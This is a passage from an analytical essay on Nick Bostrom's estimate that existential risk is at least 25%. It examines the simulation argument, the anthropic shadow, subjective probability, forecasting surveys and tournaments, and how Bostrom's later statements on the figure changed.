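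Two coincidences could mislead a reader looking for the origin of Bostrom's 25%. Gott's rule, which Bostrom thought was wrong, gives a 25% chance that fewer than 20 billion people are still to be born. If the population levelled off at 12 billion and people lived to 80, that many births would take about 130 years, which is close to the "next century or two" that Bostrom discusses. His example about Crick and Watson also uses a 25% chance of extinction by 2100, a figure of his own based on "ordinary empirical considerations". He introduces it with "say", and an author who needs a probability for an example may well choose a quarter. The example is weak evidence that he had the number in mind, and it is no evidence that he had calculated it.

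Even a sound doomsday argument would not give a probability of existential disaster, because it concerns how many people will be born, and there could be few births for other reasons. Bostrom points out that the population might shrink but last for a very long time. Humans might also turn into posthumans who belong to a different reference class. In that case the argument would show only that the change is likely to come before vastly more humans have lived, which Bostrom would consider good news. Leslie, who accepts the argument, still thought humanity had about a 70% chance of colonising the galaxy, partly because he believed that the argument is much weaker if the future is not yet determined.

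### The simulation argument

Bostrom thinks some other arguments of this kind may do better, such as the one from the Fermi paradox and his own simulation argument. The simulation argument concerns "ancestor-simulations", computer models of past people detailed enough to have minds like ours. A posthuman civilisation might have enough computing power to run huge numbers of them.

The arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations like ours that reach posthumanity, and let *n* be the average number of ancestor-simulations that each of these runs, with as many people in each simulation as in one real history. For every real history there are then *p* × *n* simulated ones, so the fraction of people like us who live in simulations is

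*pn* ÷ (*pn* + 1)

If one civilisation in ten survives and each survivor runs a thousand simulations, *pn* is 100 and about 99% of people like us are simulated. Simulated people can't tell that they are simulated, so each of us should be about 99% sure that we are. The argument avoids the problem of choosing a reference class because it only compares people who can't tell their situations apart. Bostrom says it needs only "fairly uncontroversial parts" of the theory.

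Most people don't believe that they live in a simulation. To be consistent, they must think either that almost no civilisation like ours reaches posthumanity, or that almost none of those that do contains anyone who runs many simulations. If posthuman civilisations would run a thousand simulations each on average, for example, then someone who gives less than a 10% chance to being simulated has to believe that fewer than one civilisation in 9,000 reaches posthumanity.

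Bostrom calls this conclusion pessimistic because it rules out much of what people hope for. The future they usually imagine has many free and wealthy individuals with motives like ours, some of whom would presumably want to simulate their ancestors. Anyone who expects that future has to accept that we are probably already in a simulation, which somebody could switch off. To be sure that we are real, they would have to believe either that those future people will never exist or that they will lack the freedom, wealth or curiosity to run such simulations.

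The simulation argument puts some upward pressure on estimates of the risk of existential disaster. Someone who is certain that we are not simulated and puts that risk at only 5% can give at most about 5% to the possibility that almost no civilisation becomes posthuman, because never becoming posthuman counts as a disaster. They must give the remaining 95% to the possibility that almost no posthuman civilisation runs many simulations, which is a lot of confidence about the behaviour of beings nobody has observed. Someone who divided their belief equally among the argument's three possibilities would give 33% to humanity almost certainly never becoming posthuman.

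But the simulation argument doesn't tell us how to divide our belief among the possibilities. Posthuman civilisations might refrain from running simulations because simulated people would suffer, which would not be a disaster. They might also refrain because a tyrant had forbidden it, which would be what Bostrom calls a shriek. Like the Great Filter argument, it gives the reader a set of possibilities but leaves most of the work of estimating the probability of disaster still to do.

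One later objection is that the argument undermines its own evidence. We believe that future computers will be very powerful because of the physics and the machines we see around us. If we are in a simulation, this is evidence about the simulated world and perhaps not about the one outside it. The objection is a good one against anyone who claims to know that we are 99% likely to be simulated. It is weaker against the claim that matters for the 25%, which is addressed to people who believe they are real and therefore trust their evidence about computers. They can more easily resist the argument by denying that a simulated brain would have a mind, or by doubting that anyone could ever simulate so many. Bostrom himself describes his assumptions only as not too implausible.

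### What our survival tells us

Bostrom warns against inferring, from the billions of years life has lasted on Earth and the unbroken survival of our own ancestors, that life is resilient and we are fairly safe. Nobody lives on the planets where life failed, so all observers will find that their own ancestors survived.

Bostrom concludes that our past survival gives us no ground for expecting to keep surviving, provided the universe has enough planets for some of them to be lucky. Suppose that on one theory 99% of Earth-like planets escape sterilising disasters for long enough to produce intelligent life, and that on another only 0.1% do. If Earth were the only such planet, our existence would favour the safe theory by 990 to 1. But if there are 100 billion such planets, intelligent life arises on 99 billion of them under the safe theory and on 100 million under the dangerous one. Under both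 theories, every observer looks back on an unbroken record of survival, so that record doesn't favour either theory.

In 2010 Bostrom returned to this problem in a paper with Milan Ćirković and Anders Sandberg. We can't find traces of any recent disaster that would have prevented us from existing, so we may underestimate how often such disasters happen. The paper called this effect an "anthropic shadow".

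The strength of the shadow depends on the same disputed principles as the doomsday argument. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption will favour the theory with more observers. In the example that is the safe one, again by exactly 990 to 1, which removes the shadow entirely. Someone who rejects the assumption, as Bostrom does, keeps the shadow, but perhaps only part of it, a doubt he raises himself in 2002. If natural disasters sterilised planets very often, perhaps we should expect to be "more primitive humans than we are", since most people would live soon after their species appeared and before the next disaster. On that view our long history is some evidence of safety. This reasoning depends on whether those more primitive humans belong in our reference class, and Bostrom says that the theory needed to answer this does not yet exist.

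The anthropic shadow also hides only disasters that would have prevented us from existing. Smaller ones leave a record we can study. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that impacts by smaller meteors help us estimate the probability of a species-killing one, and the same applies to any hazard that comes in many sizes. Hazards as new as engineered germs or self-copying machines have no long record for the shadow to distort.

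This argument removes a reason for optimism without adding much evidence of danger. Someone who thought the risk was low because humanity has always survived should raise their estimate, but anyone who, like Bostrom, already expected most of the danger to come from new technology has little reason to change theirs.

### Dull ways to die

The last indirect argument is psychological. Bostrom suggests that our sense of what is realistic comes partly from films, television and novels, since that is where most people encounter ideas about the future. We would then overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories, which he calls the good-story bias. He asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning, and nothing replaces it. Films about heroes who fight off an invasion of monsters or robots are more fun to watch, but he thinks sudden extinction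 may be much more probable. A careful person should therefore assign more probability to boring disasters and less to dramatic ones.

Bostrom expects correcting for good-story bias to move probability from one kind of existential disaster to another, and "possibly" to raise the total. He is right to be tentative, because many disasters on his own list are dramatic. For example, he worries far more about tiny robots consuming the biosphere than about coal running out, though the robots make a better story. A reader who took the bias seriously might want to move some of the 25% from the robots to coal depletion. Bostrom did correct for the bias in one case, giving an extremely small probability to a war between humans and robots of about human intelligence, a scenario he says is common in the mass media.

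Bostrom also reviews research on whether people misjudge risks in general, and finds the evidence mixed. About three quarters of motorists think they drive more safely than the typical driver. In one survey, 94% of sociologists thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and almost half expected to become one of the top ten in their field. These results suggest that people are too optimistic about themselves. But many researchers believe the public overestimates well-publicised dangers such as plane crashes and murders, and one study found that people overestimated a range of common risks to their own health. Another found the data consistent with people judging risks more or less rationally.

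Bostrom doesn't conclude whether people are biased toward optimism or fear, and adds that even firm findings about how they judge personal risks might not apply to existential ones. Overconfident drivers have still seen car crashes, but nobody has seen humanity go extinct, so both optimism and fear about extinction could be distorted in ways that studies of motorists would not reveal.

### What the indirect arguments add up to

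Bostrom says that the indirect arguments together add important "constraints". The word fits the Great Filter and the simulation argument, which limit the combinations of beliefs a person can consistently hold, though neither fixes the probability of disaster by itself.

How the constraints combine is harder to see, and Bostrom had no room to explain it. The simulation argument makes very low estimates harder to defend, the warning about survival removes one reason for them, and the good-story bias may raise the total a little. All three favor a higher estimate, which could explain why Bostrom thought that 25% might be too low. But he does not say how large any of these effects is, and someone who began at 3% could take all three into account and still end up well below 25%.

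Bostrom bases his claim that the worst risks are man-made on the particular hazards, and he calls it "an open question" whether the indirect arguments also support it.

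## What does it mean that the figure is subjective, and can it be defended?

The 25% figure does not follow by calculation from either the list of hazards or the indirect arguments, so it rests on Bostrom's own judgment. He calls it his subjective opinion, but he means something stricter than a matter of taste on which nobody can be wrong.

### Risks that turn out to be impossible

Bostrom explains his view of probability with the first test of an atomic bomb. Some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere in a runaway chain reaction, and Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific leader, ordered a study beforehand. We now know that such a reaction was physically impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because a risk exists whenever people have some reason, given what they know at the time, to think a disaster possible.

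A subjective probability can change while the world stays the same. The atmosphere was no safer after Oppenheimer's study than before it, but a well-informed person had less reason to worry. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom gives the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives there. In a footnote, he allows that people who lived through plagues or close encounters with comets may have been reasonable to think the end was near, given how little they knew. He suggests that perhaps even believers in religious prophecies of doom were reasonable, and that repentance or prayer might have looked like a sensible precaution.

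Bostrom's 25% figure was a judgment about what the evidence supported in 2002, so humanity's survival a thousand years from now would not refute it.

This account explains how a risk can exist without a known danger, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is. A hiker in Norway can't see to the back of a cave either, and she has no reason to put the chance of a lion at 25%. Bostrom seems to accept this. He describes the duty to act on subjective risk as the core wisdom of the precautionary principle, and warns that stronger versions, such as rules about the burden of proof, easily become simplistic. He therefore can't defend his figure by asking doubters to prove that the future is safe.

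### Betting on the end of the world

In another footnote Bostrom suggests thinking of the best current estimate as the odds in a betting market, an idea he takes from Robin Hanson. If a contract that pays $100 when a claim comes true sells for $25, the traders put the claim's probability at about 25%. He offers this only as an illustration, because "only a fool would bet on human extinction". Nobody would be left to pay the winner, so the contract's price would be close to zero however likely traders thought extinction was.

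Beard and colleagues describe some attempts to get round this. Metaculus has a question on human extinction, but it has to ask its users to answer in good faith. Hanson proposed that people trade in something that would be useful after a catastrophe, such as access to a shelter, and Toby Ord suggested markets in near misses, such as a large asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit. Shelter prices could reveal what traders think only about catastrophes that leave survivors. A market in near misses would still leave somebody to judge the hardest step, from near miss to disaster.

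Another way to bet on extinction is to pay the pessimist in advance. Ignoring interest, someone who gives a 25% chance of extinction before a certain date should be willing to take $75 now and repay $100 on that date if anyone is still around. This could work for a forecast about the next five years. Over a century, interest would far exceed the original sum and neither party would live to settle. Bostrom gave no date, so nobody could have set a repayment date for a bet on his figure.

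### An opinion that others can get wrong

If stating a probability only meant reporting how confident one felt, Bostrom could hardly call lower figures "misguided", because someone who felt 5% confident and gave that figure would be reporting her own state of mind correctly.

Bostrom's 2013 wording resolves most of the tension. He takes probability to be "(something like) the credence that an ideally reasonable observer should assign" on the evidence now available. The word "should" implies that some estimates are better than others, and Bostrom's own could be one of the worse ones. "My subjective opinion" then marks his 25% as a fallible judgment about what the evidence supports, much as a doctor might say that, in her opinion, waiting would be a mistake. Bostrom already points this way in the 2002 paper, where he asks for the "best" estimate, not just anyone's.

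The remaining question is whether the evidence supports only one credence. Suppose one person has a prior of 1% and another a prior of 25%, and both then get evidence that is three times as likely if disaster is coming as if it isn't. The first moves to about 3% and the second to 50%. To get from 1% to 25%, the first would need evidence 33 times as likely if disaster is coming as if it isn't. Beard and colleagues point out that in most sciences the starting point matters little, because evidence keeps arriving. Evidence about extinction is so scarce that the starting point matters a great deal.

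Two careful people could agree on every fact in Bostrom's paper and still end up at 5% and 40% if they started from different probabilities. Appealing to an ideally reasonable observer would settle their dispute only if reason determined the starting probability as well as how to revise it. Bostrom doesn't argue that it does, and his phrase "something like" leaves the question open. To show that 5% was misguided, he would have needed to establish either that a low starting probability was unreasonable or that the evidence was strong enough to overcome it.

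### The case for the figure

Someone who prefers 1% usually has no better derivation than Bostrom had for 25%. Declining to give a number doesn't avoid making a judgment, because a government that ignores the risk is already treating it as tiny. Bostrom made a similar point in 2013, writing that most of the risk may lie in speculative scenarios to which no rigorous method assigns precise probabilities, and that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible.

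Bostrom could also claim that different kinds of evidence agree. The indirect arguments don't depend on guesses about future technology, so a mistake about nanotechnology would not affect them. Agreement would be strong support if each argument separately led to a substantial probability, but by his own account the Great Filter provides little information and the doomsday argument doesn't apply. His estimate therefore depends mostly on the particular hazards and the expectation that people will invent others.

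His best argument for distrusting very low estimates concerns reassurance. Physicists have argued that particle accelerators can't destroy the Earth because cosmic rays collide in nature at far higher energy densities. Bostrom finds this more comforting than a bare appeal to current theory, but he notes that something other than energy density might matter. In 2013 he puts the point generally, citing a 2010 paper by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. The chance that a reassuring analysis contains a hidden flaw may be much greater than the chance of disaster it arrives at. The full probability of a disaster *X* is

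*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* if the analysis is sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(*X* if it is flawed) × *P*(flawed)

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis is flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand. The total chance is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

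Correcting for the chance that an analysis is flawed makes a large difference to tiny probabilities but is much less helpful near 25%. One in ten million is still negligible compared with a quarter. Suppose a careful analysis puts the risk at 1%, and the chance of disaster is even if that analysis is flawed. To raise the estimate to 25%, a person would have to think the analysis 49% likely to be flawed, and someone with that much doubt would have little reason to start from the 1% estimate.

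Allowing for errors in reasoning can also lower an estimate. Suppose someone's reasoning leads to 25%, but she sees a 40% chance that it is flawed and would estimate 3% if it were. Her overall figure should then be about 16%. Allowing for mistakes pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. This counts against a confident 0.01%, but it also makes a confident claim that nothing below 25% is reasonable harder to defend.

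There may also be a psychological reason for a higher figure. In a survey of cognitive biases, Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI risk, suggested that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. This is a reason to distrust feeling comfortable about the future, but it doesn't show how much to correct for that feeling.

### The case against it

Bostrom published no derivation, so critics can't point to the step they disagree with. According to Beard and colleagues, anyone who gives a subjective probability must also give reasons for it, so that others can challenge or update the result. Bostrom gave reasons for worry, but none of them supports 25% rather than 10% or 60%.

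Nobody has had feedback to learn from either. A weather forecaster who says 25% finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts she knows whether rain follows about a quarter of them. If the risk of existential disaster is 25% per century, the chance of getting from 2002 to 2026 without one was about 93%. If it is 1% per century, the chance was 99.8%. Someone who thought these two rates equally likely in 2002 should now give the higher one a probability of 48%. Twenty-four years of survival therefore barely help us choose between them, and even that small change is disputed because of the observation selection effects that Bostrom studied. His forecast also has no deadline, so there will never be a date by which it has failed.

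Bostrom himself wrote in 2006 that there may also be a publication bias, since people who believe the risk is large might be more likely to publish books about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people know the subject well, and that ten put the risk at 30% and ninety at 2%. If five of the ten write books and only three of the ninety do, the average published estimate is 19.5%, while the average among all 100 is 4.8%.

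Bostrom replied that "everybody who has seriously looked at the issue agrees that the risks are considerable". This doesn't remove the selection bias, because people who already suspect that the risk is large are also more likely to look at it seriously. Some of them may have become worried by studying the evidence, in which case their agreement is some evidence of the risk, but we can't tell from a list of published estimates whether the worry or the study came first. The bias mostly weakens the support that Bostrom could draw from other pessimists such as John Leslie and Martin Rees. It doesn't affect the strength of his own arguments.

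These objections weaken Bostrom's claim that a lower estimate would be "misguided" more than they weaken the 25% figure. In 2002, a person could reasonably have put the chance of disaster, with no deadline, at 25% or more. But to establish that someone who said 10% was mistaken, Bostrom would have to show where their reasoning failed, and he doesn't.

### One person's opinion among ten methods

Beard and colleagues explicitly discuss Bostrom's 25%. They found that 45% of the 66 sources they reviewed, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to models, data or analytical arguments. They also rated ten methods, on a scale from very low to high, for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication.

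| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolating from past events, or simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees, which map how failures combine | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks, which link events by conditional probabilities | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
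| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaging a survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Giving some forecasters more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Training experts and structuring their discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

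Leaving accessibility aside, only analytical arguments score worse overall than one person's opinion. Beard and colleagues compare Bostrom's figure with those of Rees and the economist Nicholas Stern, which they class as opinions given without clear reasoning. They add that Bostrom seems to have started from a prior based on analytical arguments and then updated it on "the balance of evidence". If so, he combined the two weakest methods in the table. But Bostrom rejected the only analytical argument that could have supplied a number, so this reading fits the 2002 paper poorly. The figure looks more like an opinion formed after a long survey of hazards.

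Bostrom could have improved the estimate with little effort. Beard and colleagues say that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, and they recommend splitting the total into separate threats with a probability for each. That is close to Bostrom's direct method, which he described without supplying the probabilities. Beard and colleagues suspect that researchers avoid such steps to protect their reputations, because admitting uncertainty makes them sound less credible and showing their reasoning exposes their mistakes. Bostrom did admit uncertainty about the 25%, but only by saying that the probability might be higher.

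Beard and colleagues call their ratings of the methods informal, and nobody can check the methods against a record of extinctions. A more formal method can also mislead. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory research on influenza would cause a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than 10 million, though a reader could at least trace the disagreement to its source.

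Seth Baum replied in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (2020) that easier methods tend to give worse results, and that people easily overlook the flaws in quick estimates. He also observed that decision-makers often care less about the number than about what they can learn from the analysis behind it. By that standard, Bostrom's catalogue of hazards is more useful than the 25% figure. Beard, Rowe and Fox answered in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020). They accepted the trade-off between rigour and ease, but argued that researchers on existential risk could easily do better on both.

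### The tournament of 2022

When Beard and colleagues wrote, no superforecasters had tried to predict human extinction. The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, which asked more than 2,000 people to forecast world events. It found that some did consistently well on all sorts of questions and could outperform professional intelligence analysts.

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results Karger and colleagues reported, put the question to such forecasters and to specialists in the hazards. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them, with prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. The median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe by 2100 that would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year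 period, the medians were 20% for specialists and 9% for superforecasters.

Both extinction figures are far below 25%, but they cover only extinction in this century. Someone who agreed with the median specialist could still reach Bostrom's minimum by assigning another 19 percentage points to later extinctions and to disasters that leave survivors. Someone who agreed with the superforecasters' 1% would need to assign another 24. That is possible, but nearly all of the 25% would then come from outcomes that most people don't think of when they hear the figure.

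The gap between the groups counts against the hope that evidence and discussion will lead careful people to one answer. The participants heard one another's arguments and had a financial reason to be accurate, yet the groups' estimates remained a factor of six apart. Specialists know the hazards, but people already worried about them may be more likely to become specialists. Superforecasters have proved their skill, but Beard and colleagues note that this skill declines markedly on questions more than a year ahead.

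The organisers' later check slightly favours the specialists, because they had underestimated progress in AI by less. But it tested forecasts that came due within about three years, and people who are good at those can still be wrong about 2100.

### Would 1% be enough?

Bostrom argues that even if 25% is too high, a probability of about 1% would still merit very serious attention. A calculation of expected deaths supports this claim. About six billion people were alive in 2002, so a 1% chance that all of them would die amounts to 60 million expected deaths, not counting people who might have lived later.

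Rowe and Beard say a probability can be used to predict an event, to decide which risks to prioritize, or to get people to coordinate. Coordination needs the least accuracy. If everyone accepts a lower bound, even a very low one, they can agree that a risk matters without knowing its true size. Bostrom's 1% works better for this than his 25% because far more people can accept it.

It does much less for a government deciding how much to spend. A programme that removed a tenth of all existential risk would remove 2.5 percentage points if the total is 25% but only 0.1 if the total is 1%, so it would be worth 25 times as much in the first case. A telescope survey that removes a known amount of asteroid risk is worth the same whatever the total. In another footnote, Bostrom says that a million dollars could make a vast difference to the amount of research on existential risks but very little difference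 to world peace. That is a good argument for funding the research, but it depends on how neglected the subject was and would be just as good if the total were 1%.

A total of 1% also doesn't show which hazard to tackle first, because nearly all of it might come from engineered germs, or nearly all from superintelligence. Rowe and Beard say that knowing which risks are more likely than others can be enough for that decision. Bostrom's rough rankings provide this without any total, though a planner would also need to know how much each hazard would cost to reduce.

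Bostrom doesn't say how low the probability could fall before the subject stopped deserving attention. In 2013 he calls the size of the stakes perhaps the strongest reason for judging the risk "significant". He must mean significant for practical purposes, since high stakes don't make a disaster more likely. A one-in-a-million chance might be enough to deserve attention from someone who counts all the people who might ever live. If she counted only the six billion alive in 2002, the same chance would amount to 6,000 expected deaths, and many ordinary dangers would deserve more of her attention.

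## Did Bostrom stand by the figure later?

Bostrom repeated the 25% twice in 2006, in an essay and on stage, where he added that such numbers were "really grabbed from a hat, to some extent". Afterwards he mostly reported what other people thought. When an interviewer asked him in 2019 how likely it was that we were doomed, he explained why the question was hard to answer and gave no number. He neither withdrew the 25% nor argued for it again on any of these occasions.

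### A smaller number in 2005

Bostrom misstated the figure when he first mentioned it again, in his July 2005 TED talk *A philosophical quest for our biggest problems* (Bostrom 2005). He named existential risk as one of humanity's three biggest problems, along with death and the fact that life is seldom as good as it could be. According to the transcript on HOPE English, a language-learning site, he said that he had written a long paper on the subject and that assigning "a less than 20 percent probability would be a mistake".

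Bostrom was describing the 2002 paper, which gives 25%, so the 20% is almost certainly a slip (his own or the transcriber's) and not a new estimate. He also misstated John Leslie's estimate, telling the audience that Leslie had put the chance that we will fail to survive this century at 50%. Leslie's figure was 30% over five hundred years. The 50% is Martin Rees's estimate, which Bostrom attributed to him in the next sentence.

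Bostrom told the audience to take the exact figures "with a big grain of salt" and relied instead on the agreement of everybody who had studied the question that the risk was substantial. If he had thought of 25% as a precise minimum, he probably would not have moved it by five points in a prepared talk. He seems to have cared much more about the claim that the risk was substantial than about the exact minimum.

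### Leslie, Rees and Bostrom side by side

Six months later, in "Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?" (January 2006), Bostrom returned to the 25% figure and set it beside the views of three other writers, including Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar. The estimates aren't directly comparable because they concern different events over different periods.

| Writer | What might happen | By when | How likely, as Bostrom reports it |
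|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | Humans go extinct | Within 500 years | More than 30% |
| Rees | Our present civilisation on Earth does not survive | By the end of this century | At least 50% |
| Posner | Not specified | Not specified | "greater than is commonly supposed" |
| Bostrom | An existential disaster | No date | At least 25% |

If Leslie's 30% estimate for extinction within five centuries is correct, the probability of existential disaster should be about 30% or more, which is above Bostrom's minimum. Extinction would be an existential disaster unless some worthy successor had replaced us, and Bostrom's estimate has no time limit. But Leslie believed in the doomsday argument and Bostrom thought it a mistake to apply it to our case, so Leslie's number may include an increase that Bostrom would have taken out. Leslie's estimate from the hazards alone was about 5% over 200 years. At a constant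 rate that makes 12% over 500 years, which is less than half of Bostrom's minimum.

Rees's estimate gives much weaker support, although it is the highest of the three. A civilisation can collapse and recover, which Bostrom's definition counts as endurable. If our civilisation has a 50% chance of collapsing this century, and one collapse in ten is permanent, then Rees is right but collapse adds only 5 percentage points to the risk of existential disaster. Bostrom would also count a world government that permanently froze progress, which Rees might not.

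When Bostrom writes in the essay that everybody who has seriously looked at the issue agrees, he can only mean that they agree the risks are "considerable". The three numbers don't corroborate one another, because they don't measure the same thing.

Bostrom's assessment of the hazards had also shifted a little. In 2002 he ranked nuclear war second among the sudden extinctions. In the 2006 essay he thinks existing stockpiles are probably too small to cause human extinction even in an all-out war, and worries about larger arsenals in the future. He also writes that the magnitude of existential risk "becomes larger or smaller depending on human action". If that is so, a probability from 2001 would still be right in 2006 only if little had changed or the changes had cancelled out, which he doesn't discuss. He writes that he "argued in a paper in 2001" for the 25%. This reads as an endorsement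 because he raises no doubts about it, but he is reporting an old judgment and gives no sign of having reassessed the probability.

Bostrom may have repeated the figure once more in a 2009 article with the same title, published in the *Review of Contemporary Philosophy*. However, its abstract mentions only that existential risks deserve serious attention and that many of the biggest ones come from human activity.

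### "Grabbed from a hat"

Bostrom spoke most frankly about the figure at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of machines smarter than people. In the version the IEET posted the following year, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (Bostrom, 2007), he cites Leslie's 30%, Rees's 50% and Posner's verdict, then his own estimate: "I wrote a paper a few years ago, where I said 25%". He adds that all of these numbers are "really grabbed from a hat, to some extent" and very subjective.

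Bostrom later left out the words "lower than", which turned his minimum into a plain estimate. People who retell the claim often make the same change, and they are harder to blame for it because he did it too.

With the remark about the hat, he probably meant that the evidence supports a rough size for the risk, not an exact figure. He plainly didn't think he had picked the numbers entirely at random, because he went on to say that all four writers concur that the risk is "alarmingly high". If the numbers were random, the four would have nothing to agree on, and there would be nothing misguided about 5%. His view is sensible, but it supports the word "substantial" better than it supports a minimum. To call 20% misguided and 25% acceptable, he would need to be able to tell the two apart, and he admits that he can't when he says that his number came partly from a hat.

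In the same talk he went through the four classes again and changed the list of bangs. Badly programmed superintelligence moved from fourth place to second. He thought the nuclear arsenals of the day were probably too small to cause an existential disaster. He was less worried about physics disasters because he and the physicist Max Tegmark had published what he called a "very reassuring upper bound" on that risk in *Nature*. He also added supervolcanoes and radiation from space, which he had left out in 2002 as too unlikely.

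Two of these changes should have lowered his total and one should have raised it, yet he quoted the same figure. He hadn't published a probability for any hazard, so nobody can check whether the changes cancelled out. The simpler explanation is that he repeated the old number without recalculating it.

He also said that the order of the list was "to some extent arbitrary" and did not show which dangers were greatest at the time. Nanotechnological weapons could not kill anyone yet because nobody had any, but he ranked them high because they were a likely cause if an existential disaster were "ever" going to happen. This is some evidence that he gave the 25% no deadline because he was thinking about the whole future, although elsewhere in the talk he compares natural and man-made dangers over the next hundred years.

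### The Oxford survey

Bostrom next collected other people's estimates. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal survey of participants at a conference held in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. Participants gave their best guess at the chance of several kinds of disaster before 2100. The table gives the median answer to each question, the middle one when the answers are put in order.

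| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
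| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

The median estimate for AI killing a billion people is the same as for AI causing extinction, which would imply that an AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone. For a natural pandemic, the median for extinction is a hundred times lower than for a billion deaths. Medians for two questions can come from different people, so it may be that no respondent held exactly these views, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the respondents saw AI as a different sort of danger.

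The eight extinction medians add up to 17.6%, or about 16% if the hazards are independent. Both figures are too high because nuclear wars are also counted as wars. The 19% for any cause therefore leaves at least a few percentage points for hazards not in the table. Sandberg and Bostrom did not intend the list to be complete, and respondents added other hazards, including totalitarian world government, ecological collapse, asteroid impacts and physics experiments. But medians of separate questions don't have to add up, so we can't infer much from the size of the remainder.

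Sandberg and Bostrom say that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, though some people may have left a box blank because they thought the probability was zero. Leaving out those zeros could raise the median considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 19%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, so the median is 19%. If four more people left the question blank and meant zero, counting their answers would lower the median to 5%.

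They also mention two biases. One is unpacking bias, the tendency to give something a higher probability when its parts are spelled out, as they are in a form that lists eight ways for people to die in large numbers. The other is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Examples would come easily to people who had spent several days listening to talks about catastrophe.

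Sandberg and Bostrom plot the individual answers as dots but don't say how many people answered. The respondents had all chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, so they weren't a representative sample of the experts of the day. Many of them presumably knew Bostrom's paper, and if so, their answers are not independent of his estimate.

Still, the result fits the 25% better than later surveys do. The median respondent gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, while Bostrom's figure has no deadline and includes disasters that leave survivors. To reach 25%, that respondent would only have to give a 7.4% chance to a disaster that came after 2100 or left survivors, assuming humanity wasn't extinct by 2100. In the 2022 tournament, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, which is much further from 25%.

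The 19% comes from other people's guesses and is not a new estimate by Bostrom. He was the second author of the report that collected them, and its cover carries a notice that the views in it do not necessarily reflect those of the institute he ran.

### Ten to twenty per cent

In a 2012 interview with Ross Andersen of *The Atlantic*, Bostrom again ranked the dangers from future technology above natural ones. In the long extract in io9's *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?*, he gives no figure for the total risk or for how far people underestimate it.

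In his 2013 paper on existential risk as a global priority, Bostrom writes that people who have studied the question typically put the total risk for this century at 10–20%. He presents this range as other people's, and adds that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment and that the most reasonable estimate might be substantially higher or lower.

The 10–20% range isn't a reduction from 25%, because Bostrom doesn't say that the range is his own view, and it covers only one century, while the older figure has no time limit. Someone who puts the risk this century at 20% reaches 25% overall if, assuming humanity survives the century, the chance of disaster in all the time after it is about 6%. If the risk this century is 10%, the later chance must be about 17%. Anyone who expects humanity to stay in danger for several more centuries could agree with both figures.

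His tone had changed, however. In 2002 he said only that the best estimate might be higher than his number, but in 2013 he said it might be higher or lower. He had also once called it misguided to go below 25%, and he now described a range entirely below 25% as typical of people who had studied the matter, without criticising it. He may have become more tolerant of lower estimates, if he had meant the 25% for roughly this century, but if he had always meant it to cover a longer period, he had no reason to criticise the lower range. The 2013 paper doesn't mention the old figure at that point, so both readings remain open.

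The Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a web page from about the same time, has almost the same sentence. It follows a blunter one: "It is not possible to quantify rigorously the total level of existential risk." The page doesn't name its writer, so it shows the institute's position under Bostrom's direction and is not strictly his own statement. The institute's reason, given further down the page, is that there is no rigorously scientific way to predict how people will use technologies that don't exist yet.

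That is a fair reason for not calling any total rigorous, but it doesn't rule out giving one as a judgment, which is all Bostrom claimed to do in 2002. The two texts also differ slightly in wording. In the paper the most reasonable *estimate* might be higher or lower, whereas on the website the "real risk" might be. The paper's wording fits Bostrom's account of probability better.

The Future of Humanity Institute also warns, in answer to a question about failed predictions of doom, that such predictions can make sensible work on risk look silly, and that some overconfident ones have looked scientific. It gives the early 1970s forecasts of the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the Club of Rome as possible examples. It doesn't connect this warning to the 25% estimate, which has no deadline.

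### The years of *Superintelligence*

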